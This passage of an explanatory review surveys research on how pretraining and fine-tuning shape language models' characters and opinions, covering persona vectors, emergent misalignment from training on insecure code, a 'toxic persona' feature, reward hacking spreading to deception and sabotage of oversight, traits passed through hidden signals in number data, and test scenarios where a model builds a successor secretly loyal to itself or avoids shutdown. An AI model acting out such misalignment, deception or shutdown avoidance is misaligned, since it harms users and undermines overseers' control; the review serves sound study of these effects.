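Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, and μ is the typical length of the model's activations at that layer, so c sets the size of the push as a fraction of μ.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, averaging (4, 5) for evil continuations and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The persona vector would be the difference, (3, 4), which has length 5. If normal activations have length 20 and c is 0.5, steering adds a vector of length 10 in the same direction, (6, 8). Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

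### How early do the directions form?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model. They measured how much each vector raised the trait's score on 20 new, neutral situations.

The first usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. The representations may have formed earlier, since earlier checkpoints couldn't write coherently enough or portray the trait. The vector for evil was close to full strength almost immediately, while the one for humour still barely worked at the end of pretraining.

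After training on 21 billion tokens, the model continued "If Alex had to deal with competitors in business" by saying that Alex would produce things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, it wrote that the only way to get rid of them was to kill them. Random vectors of the same size and vectors computed after shuffling the evil and harmless labels had almost no effect, so the change depends on the vector's direction and not just on disturbing the model.

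Vectors from these early checkpoints also steered the finished Olmo 3 Instruct, although their cosine similarity to the final base model's vectors was only about 0.3. That is low but well above chance, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to zero.

A trait such as evil may correspond to a group of related directions rather than a single one. Three vectors for evil, extracted from the final base model using character descriptions, dialogues and short stories, had similarities below 0.5 with one another. Each still made the model more evil in the other formats, though one of these effects was too small to be statistically clear. If a trait does correspond to a group of directions, an early vector only needs to overlap with that group to work.

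The team also applied the base model's vectors to the model after each stage of fine-tuning. SFT weakened only the impolite vector's effect. The effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors weakened after DPO, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks reduced them only slightly further. The paper concludes that most of the suppression occurs at DPO.

A replication on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data, gave broadly similar results. Its earliest public checkpoint, at 1.4% of pretraining, already yielded usable vectors, and most vectors still worked on the finished assistant. Evil vectors were an exception, with almost no effect on the assistant if they were extracted before the model had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens. The replication did not test intermediate stages of fine-tuning, so the finding about DPO comes from Olmo 3 alone.

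### Does pretraining set the persona?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues summarize their results as "Pretraining sets the persona; post-training only tunes its volume." Their experiments support the claim that pretraining builds a representation that remains usable after fine-tuning, but they don't show that pretraining gives the model a tendency to act on that representation.

The final base model could easily write an evil character but almost never did so unprompted. When the prompt described a malicious Alex, 72% of the model's pairs of continuations were good enough to use. Without such a description or any steering, its continuations scored an average of 1.6 out of 100 for evil. Adding the standard vector raised that average by only 13 points.

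A disposition is a matter of "volume", so if fine-tuning tunes the volume, fine-tuning sets the disposition.

A vector's strength and the behaviour it is named after can change in opposite directions. The sycophantic vector weakened during Olmo 3's DPO stage, but Blank and colleagues found that the same stage more than doubled how often the model gave way when a user objected without giving a reason.

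The persona vector experiments used one fine-tuning recipe per base model. Cross-tuning and measuring the trait without steering would be a better test of whether pretraining sets the trait's level.

### The Assistant among other characters

A whole character can also correspond to a direction in a model's activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a hive mind. Each role answered 240 questions under five instructions. The team averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average over roles from the ordinary Assistant's activations to get what they call the Assistant Axis.

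This direction is close to the one along which the characters vary most. Bards, ghosts and sea monsters are towards one end, and reviewers, analysts and consultants are towards the other. The Assistant is almost at the extreme of this main dimension but nearer the middle of the other dimensions.

To find out what the axis represents before fine-tuning, the team added it to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". With the axis added, the models described themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often as having a religious purpose. They also listed more agreeable traits, such as being friendly or kind.

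Lu and colleagues infer that the Assistant inherits much from helpful human characters and acquires other associations, including being an AI, during fine-tuning. Their results are good evidence about what the Assistant is built from, but they derived the axis from fine-tuned models, and the base models moved towards its helpful end only when steered.

Fine-tuning gives the model a default position on the axis, but a conversation can easily move the model away from it. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away when users described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The content of a user's message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis.

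Drift can matter for safety. Models gave harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time when told to play a harmful character, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when asked the same questions directly. The team then kept activations in Qwen and Llama from falling below a typical Assistant level on the axis. This reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional understanding.

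### Human-like slips

Steering a model away from the Assistant persona often makes it claim a human life story. When told to act as an economist, Qwen still said that Alibaba had developed it, but after steering it said it was born in São Paulo. When steered in the role of a debugger, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience.

Models also make milder slips without steering, such as Claude's references to "our ancestors". Marks and colleagues also describe how OpenAI's o3 claimed that it had run code on its own MacBook Pro and made mistakes while copying a number from the screen. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did.

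The panic is fairly persuasive evidence that such slips come from human characters in the pretraining data, because training for task success would be unlikely to reward something that hurts performance. The phrase "our ancestors" is weaker evidence because articles about diet often use it, so a model may reproduce it without portraying a human. SFT examples written by people or older assistants could also contain it.

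### Narrow training with broad effects

The clearest evidence that fine-tuning can change an assistant's character comes from emergent misalignment, which Betley's team first reported in 2025. The later journal version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with replies that contained undisclosed security flaws.

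The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to programming, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time after the same kind of training.

The model seems to have learned something about the intentions behind the insecure code. Training on secure code didn't cause comparable misalignment, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. A malicious character and a willingness to comply with harmful requests are separate traits. Models trained to comply with such requests didn't become broadly misaligned, and the insecure-code models generally still refused explicit harmful requests.

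This fits the persona selection model, since someone who secretly plants security flaws is more likely to be malicious than someone who supplies them on request. Training on number sequences is harder to explain this way. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers, then removed the instructions and trained GPT-4o on the lists. GPT-4o became misaligned, most clearly when the test questions had the same format as the training data. The lists contained numbers with negative associations, such as 666, but *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that numbers from a misaligned model can have this effect even after researchers remove such numbers, leaving only ones that a human reader would not see as evidence of bad character.

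Emergent misalignment doesn't require earlier alignment training. Betley and colleagues tested whether such training had prepared the models for it, perhaps by teaching them a sharp distinction between good and bad conduct. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the insecure code. It then answered every question with code, so they placed the questions inside a small web application. In that setting, the base model gave misaligned answers at a higher rate than the assistant version did. The exact rates are uncertain because some replies, such as a script that displays "join my cult", are both insecure code and misaligned.

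### The toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the internal change behind this behaviour. They trained a sparse autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then compared which features were active before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code.

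One feature controlled misalignment most strongly. In ordinary documents, it was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several other influential features represented sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

Reinforcement learning produced the same kind of change. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers, and it became more misaligned as training went on. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona". A reward is only a number, so it carries much less information than a written example. The team suggests that misalignment is easy to specify because the model already has a representation of it. This is a good argument that fine-tuning selects traits from pretraining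 rather than creating them, at least for a character as familiar as a villain.

The character is also easy to suppress. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and similar training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. However, the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

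Cheating on tasks can spread in a similar way, but results differ between studies. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning with rewards that a model could earn without doing what the developer intended. In the OpenAI experiments, models that learned to cheat on real coding problems showed more deception and sabotage of oversight, but scored 0% on the main misalignment test. The toxic persona feature had still become more active in one of these models. In the Anthropic experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, misconduct depended on whether the model could tell it was being graded. These studies used different models, rewards and tests, so it is unclear why their results differ.

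### Which documents teach a model to be a villain?

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced persona features to web text. They fine-tuned four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from almost zero to between 17% and 35%. Features for refusal and for being an assistant became less active, while those for manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak characters became more active. Strengthening one of the latter in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after fine-tuning.

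The team then searched a million web pages from Olmo 3's pretraining mix for the text that activated these features most. They found descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and bitter or mocking opinion pieces. The four models' own pretraining data isn't public, so these pages show the kind of text that may have formed the features.

Fine-tuning on this text didn't bring out misaligned characters, as it might have if the models had learned about those characters from it. After training on tidied-up versions of the pages, Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, and by then 32% of its answers were incoherent. Training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote using the pages as inspiration raised the misalignment rate to 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. Questions and answers inspired by random pages produced a rate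 of only 4.0%, so both the villainous content and the new format contributed.

Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning gives the Assistant a character the model learned in pretraining. On this account, the model learns about villains from a story about one, but it learns what the Assistant is like from a villainous reply to a user. The experiment can't confirm this because the new examples differed in two ways: they were in question-and-answer form, and a language model had written them.

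Another experiment makes the form a more likely cause. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from a public forum in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. The lowest-voted answers produced broad misalignment, so machine-written text isn't necessary. The highest-voted answers also produced some misalignment. Good chemistry answers are poor evidence of a malicious character, so training on them may instead have weakened part of the assistants' earlier safety training, a common side effect of fine-tuning on new data.

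### How much does the starting model matter?

Fine-tuning that made Qwen2.5 models misaligned didn't just return them to their pretrained state. If it had mainly undone earlier training, the misaligned models should have resembled their pretrained versions. Zhang and colleagues compared the harmlessness scores of misaligned and pretrained models question by question. On the two larger sets of questions, the average correlation was about 0.3, so the pretrained model's scores account for roughly 9% of the variation in the misaligned models' scores between questions. Average scores also usually differed between the misaligned and pretrained models.

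The models' activations on each question before fine-tuning were more informative. They predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in harmlessness after fine-tuning, whether they came from the pretrained model or the assistant. This suggests that the starting model affects where misalignment appears. But activations also encode a question's subject, and questions about power or money may elicit harmful answers from any misaligned model. Fine-tuning the same assistant on different datasets also produced different patterns of misalignment.

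The starting model may matter more for reinforcement learning than for SFT. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on "helpful-only" models, which OpenAI had trained without the usual safety data. After SFT on bad advice, these models were about as misaligned as the safety-trained ones, but after reinforcement learning they were substantially more misaligned. This is probably because SFT supplies the bad replies, while reinforcement learning depends on what the model already writes. Since the starting models differed in safety training, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

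### Installing a chosen character

Developers also change an assistant's character deliberately, through character training. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of the method. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt 11 personas, including loving, sarcastic, poetic and malicious ones.

Each persona starts with a hand-written constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model follows the constitution while answering a set of prompts, and DPO trains the smaller model to prefer those answers to its own. The smaller model then writes 10,000 reflections on its character and holds 2,000 conversations with itself. SFT on this material adds details to the persona that aren't in the constitution.

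To measure character without relying on a model's description of itself, the team gave the model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing which. Another model guessed the choice from the reply. After 25,000 such choices, the team could rank about 150 traits by how strongly each model preferred them. Training with the loving constitution made the three models' rankings much more alike, raising their average correlation from 0.44 to 0.87.

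The trained characters were also fairly robust. They usually persisted when a later instruction told the model to drop any role-play, while personas created only by prompting often did not. In a second test, the original assistant answered a question, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue. A classifier then tried to identify the intended persona from the continuation. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which has a maximum of 1.

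| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then SFT on reflections and conversations | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Scores on general ability tests mostly changed little with the loving persona and another devoted to humanity's wellbeing. They usually dropped with the malicious persona, whose constitution encourages subtly misleading answers.

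Some of the similarity between the trained models probably comes from their shared teacher, which wrote the preferred answers for all three and judged the trait choices. The models' developers had already fine-tuned them, so the original differences between them can't be attributed to pretraining. Maiya and colleagues tested the characters against contrary prompts but not against further training, and they used no model with more than 8 billion parameters. Their results show that a developer can change an assistant's default character a great deal without changing pretraining. Repeating the experiment from several base models would show how much of each model's original character remains.

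## Which stage sets a model's values and opinions?

The first tenth of supervised fine-tuning can be enough to settle which side a model takes on a question such as immigration. Preference optimization usually changes less, because the two replies in a typical pair take the same side, but it can change a great deal when the replies take different sides. Pretraining probably contributes a weak political lean, though its strength is uncertain because base models answer opinion questions inconsistently.

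### Stances, choices and predictions

Researchers measure a model's values in at least three ways. They can ask an open question and judge the stance the reply takes, make the model choose between fixed options, such as survey answers, or check how much probability the model gives to real people's answers. These measures can give different results. An assistant that declines to take sides on abortion in conversation may still pick the same side every time it has to choose a survey answer, and a model can predict voters' answers well without favouring any party.

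In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' stances during fine-tuning. They used 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, adapted from prompts by people in 75 countries. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. They averaged these probabilities across each topic's questions to get the model's stance on that topic.

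Two measures describe how a stance changes during a stage of training. Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's average probability from the start of the stage to the end. If support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the magnitude is 0.15. Drift time is the share of the stage that passes before the probability comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point. A drift time of 0.09 means the stance had nearly finished changing after 9% of the training steps.

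### How SFT sets a stance

Bhatia and colleagues trained four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, on each of two popular datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and OpenAI's chatbots, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model wrote.

On immigration, fine-tuning on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised it by 0.01 and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The other base models and topics showed the same general pattern.

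The models' stances match those in their training data. Among the training examples that resembled the test questions, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. In a closer look at 500 of the neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals to take a side and 38% were balanced discussions. Much of the neutrality therefore comes from GPT-3.5's tendency to decline such questions, which the new models learned from its replies.

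Training on Alpaca may mainly teach a model to agree, rather than give it a set of values. The topics include the death penalty, abortion and progressive economic policy, and few people support all three. Some questions also hint at the asker's opinion, so a model that sides with users could appear to have opinions of its own.

### Why ordinary preference data changes little

The team then continued training on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared DPO, PPO (the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF) and SimPO (a relative of DPO that doesn't use a frozen reference copy of the model). They concluded that preference optimization caused little or no drift.

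The reported figures only partly support that reading. On UltraFeedback, DPO changed the probability of supporting immigration by 0.02 and of supporting action on climate change by 0.01. But PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27, both larger than Alpaca's effect on support for immigration.

Still, there is a good reason to expect small changes. The probability of a reply y can be split into the probability of taking its stance s and the probability of its particular wording once the stance is settled:

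π(y|x) = π(s|x) · π(y|s,x)

DPO rewards the model for raising the log-probability of the better reply, y_w, by more than that of the worse reply, y_l. The part of this difference that depends on stance is

log[π(s_w|x)/π_ref(s_w|x)] − log[π(s_l|x)/π_ref(s_l|x)]

If both replies support immigration, s_w and s_l are equal, and their difference stays zero even if the probability of support changes. Doubling that probability, for example, adds log 2 to both terms. Training on such a pair therefore doesn't push the model towards either stance and can only change the wording. If the better reply supports immigration and the worse one opposes it, making support more likely increases the difference, so DPO pushes the model towards support.

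Bhatia and colleagues found that most pairs in both datasets differed mainly in style, such as length and tone, and very little in stance.

The cancellation is exact only if a model can change its wording without affecting its stance. Real networks use shared parameters for both, so training that favours a confident tone might also produce more replies that take a side. The DPO data that made Olmo 3 more sycophantic contained almost no examples of giving way to a user, which shows that training on a pair of replies can teach a tendency that neither reply displays.

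### Preference data with opposing replies

To test whether the data or the method limited the drift, the team built a new dataset in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answered 9,453 prompts twice, once supporting a value and once opposing it. They marked the supporting reply as better in one version of the dataset and the opposing reply as better in the other. The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance changed in the smaller Llama model after SFT on WildChat.

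| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | Support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty | Oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

DPO can clearly override what SFT taught. On abortion, it turned a mostly neutral model into a firm supporter or a firm opponent with almost equal ease. Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO strengthens a stance the model already favours and moves the model only partway towards one it doesn't, which may describe the results on the death penalty but not those on abortion.

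The differences between methods are harder to interpret. PPO penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, and models drifted more when the team weakened that penalty. But the team trained DPO with a learning rate 20 times that used for PPO and SimPO, which could explain part of DPO's larger effect. PPO's near-zero results may not be general either. In models that began with SFT on Alpaca, PPO reportedly raised opposition to immigration by 0.37, but the published figures are identical for a Llama and a Qwen model, so at least one set must be wrong.

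A value can be set at DPO rather than SFT. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tests how strongly a model favours harmless options over harmful ones. In Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, this preference stayed flat from the base model through SFT, then jumped at DPO. Olmo 3 32B Think went through the same sequence of stages but stayed near the base model's level throughout. Instruct's DPO pairs compare chat replies, while Think's compare strong reasoning with weak reasoning.

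### Does the order of the stages matter?

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly controlled the mix of opinions in the training data. They took 200 American survey questions on which the most common Democratic and Republican answers fall on opposite sides of the scale, along with smaller sets that compare education levels and religious groups. They trained on half of the questions, each in 25 rewordings, and used the other half to test whether the opinions spread to new questions.

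The team made 11 versions of the training data, in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) in five ways: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, by a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, or by both in either order. GRPO scored eight attempts at each question and rewarded those that matched the chosen group's answer. In the main experiment, every stage before the last used an even mix.

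A model's agreement score is the share of its answers that match one group, counting only answers that match one of the two groups. Amplification is how much further that score is from 50% than the training mix is. If 70% of the training answers are Democratic and the model's agreement score with Democrats is 85%, the amplification is 15 points. The highest possible average across the mixes is 25 points. The table shows the published results averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups.

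| Training path | Amplification, trained questions | Amplification, new questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15 | −5 |
| SFT, DPO | +17 | −7 |
| SFT, GRPO | +9 | −8 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4 | −10 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +13 | −9 |

On new questions, the models also shifted towards the majority in the data, but by less than expected from the mix, so those scores are negative.

Some amplification comes from counting only each model's most probable answer. A model that learned a 70/30 split perfectly would be counted as giving the majority's answer to every question. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the full probabilities. Amplification shrank on every path, most for SFT alone, but remained positive on average. When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement scores stayed close to the training mix.

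The team also tested how easily further training removes a preference, using 11 Llama models they had trained to agree with Democrats anywhere from 0% to 99% of the time. A second round of SFT on a roughly even mix brought all of them to 50%. DPO on an even mix left them close to where they started, and the most partisan models needed data with a clear majority from the other side to reach 50%. With SFT, DPO and GRPO in sequence, 4 of the 11 could not reach 50% with any final mix. This comparison is a little unfair because the DPO stage in that sequence used the original partisan mix, so those models had been trained on it twice before the correction.

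A model retrained to give different opinions can also be less stable than it looks. When Llama models had learned Republican answers first and Democratic ones later, halving the parameter changes from the last training stage flipped 59% of their Democratic answers, compared with 1% for models that had learned Democratic answers from the start.

These results mostly agree with Bhatia and colleagues'. SFT quickly shifts a model's opinions towards those in the fine-tuning data, and DPO shifts them only if the preferred replies favour one side overall. Reinforcement learning had more effect here than PPO usually did in *Value Drifts*, which is unsurprising because Liu and colleagues did not penalise the model for diverging from its starting version.

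Neither study measured how much pretraining contributes. Liu and colleagues did not score their base models, which chose the first option at least 95% of the time whatever the question. But their published averages allow an indirect test, because the 11 mixes are symmetrical and a lean left over from pretraining would pull a model's average agreement away from 50%. After fine-tuning, the three models averaged between 48% and 52% on trained questions and between 43% and 57% on new ones. Any inherited lean was therefore small compared with the effect of the fine-tuning data, which could move agreement from almost 0% to almost 100%.

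A model can also pick up opinions from fine-tuning data that doesn't express any. Liu and colleagues had opinionated Llama models answer 5,000 questions from a test of grammar and common sense, a test of general knowledge or a set of school maths problems, then trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination, the smaller models' opinions shifted towards their teacher's, even when the smaller models came from the Qwen or OLMo family. A developer who fine-tunes a model on another assistant's maths solutions may therefore also give it some of that assistant's political opinions.

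### Fine-tuned models predict people less well

Opinion surveys cover a small part of human behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. In one experiment, people pressed a key to indicate whether strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" were English words. The researchers give the model a participant's session so far and record the probability it assigns to that person's next response.

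In the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, almost every fine-tuned model was worse at predicting people than its own base model. The average gap (Cohen's d, the difference divided by the standard deviation) was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. All three are small, since researchers conventionally call even 0.2 a small effect. But the gap for Qwen's instruction-tuned models has grown, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

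Overconfidence may partly explain why the fine-tuned models predict people's choices less well, but it can't be the only cause. Suppose people choose the left-hand option 70% of the time. A model that gives that option a 70% probability has an average loss of 0.61, and a model that gives it 95% has a loss of 0.93. Both models still rank the same option as most likely, so both are right 70% of the time. If overconfidence were the whole explanation, fine-tuned models would therefore be as accurate as base models. Binz and colleagues tested this on experiments with a fixed set of options and found that the fine-tuned models were also less accurate.

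The prompt format doesn't explain the gap either. The assistants did even worse in their own chat formats than in the plain text used for the main results, so the base models' advantage didn't come from using plain text.

The result from Binz and colleagues appears to conflict with the regression by Studdiford and colleagues, in which instruction tuning was among the best predictors of human-like similarity judgements. The tasks differ, and Binz and colleagues isolate the effect of fine-tuning better because they compare each model with its own base model.

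Fine-tuning doesn't have to make a model worse at predicting people. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier collection of psychology experiments, predicted people better than its base model on new tasks, with an effect size of 0.28. Assistants probably predict people less well because developers train them to give correct and helpful answers, which people often don't give. The gap was largest for language and reasoning tasks. The gap is also partly a loss of ability rather than a change in values, since the test measures how well the model predicts someone else's answers.

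### Where does the political lean come from?

Many studies have found that assistants lean left. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) reviews this work and notes that newer tests confirm the lean but show that older ones exaggerated it. Small changes in a question's format can also substantially shift a model's apparent position.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of models' political views in their training data. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, they used language models to label samples of the documents used to train Olmo 3 and two older models.

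| Olmo 3 training data | Share with a political lean | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.0% | 1.8 |
| Midtraining | 4.9% | 1.7 |
| SFT | 2.6% | 6.3 |
| DPO | 2.3% | 4.5 |

The fine-tuning data contains proportionally less political content than the pretraining data, but that content is much more one-sided. On news articles, the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance toward the left may be greater.

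The team then tested the models on 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites, collecting 2,160 answers to each. Every Olmo 3 checkpoint, including the base model, leaned the same way. For example, they favoured a larger welfare state and more environmental protection, and opposed restrictions on migration. The base model's stances were weaker, and it had no statistically clear position on two of the eight policy areas.

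Across those eight areas, the base model's stances correlated at 0.91 with those in its midtraining data, and the SFT model's correlated at 0.96 with those in the SFT data. Ceron and colleagues suggest that pretraining already establishes the match. But the correlations can't show which data is responsible. All the datasets lean in the same direction, so a model that took its politics entirely from pretraining would still correlate strongly with the SFT data. The base model's lean is better evidence of pretraining's influence, although midtraining on assistant conversations could have produced some of that lean.

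*It's the humans, not the data* (2026), a study of attitudes to countries, points more strongly to fine-tuning. Six of the seven base models it tested were close to neutral between countries, while the versions their developers had fine-tuned were not. The clearest case is Alibaba's Qwen, whose base model was trained largely on Chinese-language data. The base model scored −0.15 for favouring China on a log-odds scale where zero is neutral, a difference that was not statistically significant. The chat model scored +2.91, equivalent to odds of about 18 to 1. The exception was GLM 4, whose base model had strong preferences that fine-tuning reduced. Its developer may have included instruction data in pretraining, but outsiders can't check this.

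Base models that score as neutral could still have a slight lean that most tests are too noisy to detect. Liu and colleagues' base models nearly always chose the first option, and a model that does this will look neutral if the researchers vary the order of the options. A weak lean may also be visible only with thousands of answers per statement, as in Ceron and colleagues' test. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites other work that also found base models relatively neutral and instruction-tuned models further left on both economics and culture.

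Pretraining can also affect values through the reward model used in RLHF. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and Gemma. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same amount of preference data from the same source. They also matched differences between the underlying models' token probabilities. An assistant trained with such a reward model could therefore acquire values from a base model other than its own.

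### Why don't cognitive biases follow the same pattern?

In the cross-tuning experiment by Itzhak and colleagues, a model's overall pattern of cognitive biases depended more on its base model than on its fine-tuning data. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, however, fine-tuning moved opinions from one extreme to the other. The training method is unlikely to explain this difference, since both teams used low-rank adaptation.

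The content of the training data is a more likely reason. Liu and colleagues trained on the same opinions they measured, and WildChat and Alpaca both contain replies on contested topics. General instruction datasets presumably contain few examples relevant to anchoring or the framing effect. Even in Liu and colleagues' experiment, opinions shifted less on questions that the training data didn't cover.

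Stances and cognitive biases also differ in structure. A stance is the answer itself, so training on a few hundred replies that take one side can change it directly. A cognitive bias is a difference between the answers to two versions of a question. If a manager would allocate 40% of the equipment in the neutral version and 55% in the loaded one, training that lowers both answers by 10 points leaves the bias at 15 points. Removing the bias requires training that affects the two versions differently, and there is no particular reason to expect ordinary data to do that.

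The persona selection model offers another possible explanation. The web contains fluent advocates of both sides of most political questions, so a base model can already write as either, and a small amount of evidence about the Assistant is enough to select one. But most human writers show the framing effect, so selecting a different character wouldn't remove it. No one has tested this explanation directly. A good test would be to fine-tune several base models on data that contradicts a cognitive bias as explicitly as Liu and colleagues' data contradicted one party's opinions.

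Such training might well succeed. Binz and colleagues cite several studies in which human-like biases tended to disappear in newer, more extensively fine-tuned models. For some biases, Itzhak and colleagues' short training runs recovered only part of the effect of full fine-tuning. The contrast between opinions and biases may therefore be smaller in current assistants than in the models from that experiment.

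## Does changing the pretraining data change the finished model?

Developers can change how a finished model behaves by changing the text it trains on before fine-tuning. The effect is clearest on multiple-choice questions that resemble the added text. In conversation and agent work, the effect ranges from nothing to a large improvement and seems to depend a lot on the fine-tuning.

Microsoft AI (2026) writes of its model MAI-Thinking-1 that pretraining and midtraining give the base model knowledge but "do not specify how the model should behave". Others expect pretraining to affect behaviour and worry about self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model might learn from films, novels and safety research that AI systems deceive people and resist shutdown, then act that way itself when told that it is an AI.

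### Four versions of the text about AI

Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled test of this idea. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, midtrained them on another 50 billion tokens, and varied only the text about AI.

The unfiltered model was trained on the full dataset. For the filtered model, the team removed documents that matched a list of keywords. Some terms, such as "HAL 9000" or "OpenAI", were enough on their own, while others counted only in combination, such as "robot" with "kills". The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including a lot of harmless text, because the team cared more about catching every relevant document than about sparing harmless ones.

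The other two models were trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, which added about 1% to the total. One set of documents described AIs that misbehave, and the other described AIs that behave well, often after considering misbehaving. The documents were written as news stories, research papers, lectures and film plots, and they explained why the AI made its choice.

The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, which draws on the forecast *AI 2027*, the model is designing its own successor. It can make the successor follow the developer's specification, or make a successor that only appears to follow the specification but is loyal to the model's own values. In every scenario, the misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, would help an AI with almost any goal.

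The team based 2,671 of the questions on articles about AI safety. For each of these questions, it generated about 2,800 documents of each kind describing similar situations. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extends beyond the situations the documents describe.

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO on data from Olmo 3. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. For the fine-tuned models, the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

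| Text about AI | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Fine-tuned, article questions | Fine-tuned, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Adding a small amount of text about well-behaved AIs worked much better than removing almost all text about AI. Filtering the data as well lowered the fine-tuned models' rate on article questions only slightly, from 9% to 7%. The benefit extended to the textbook questions, which is evidence that the models hadn't just memorized an answer to each scenario.

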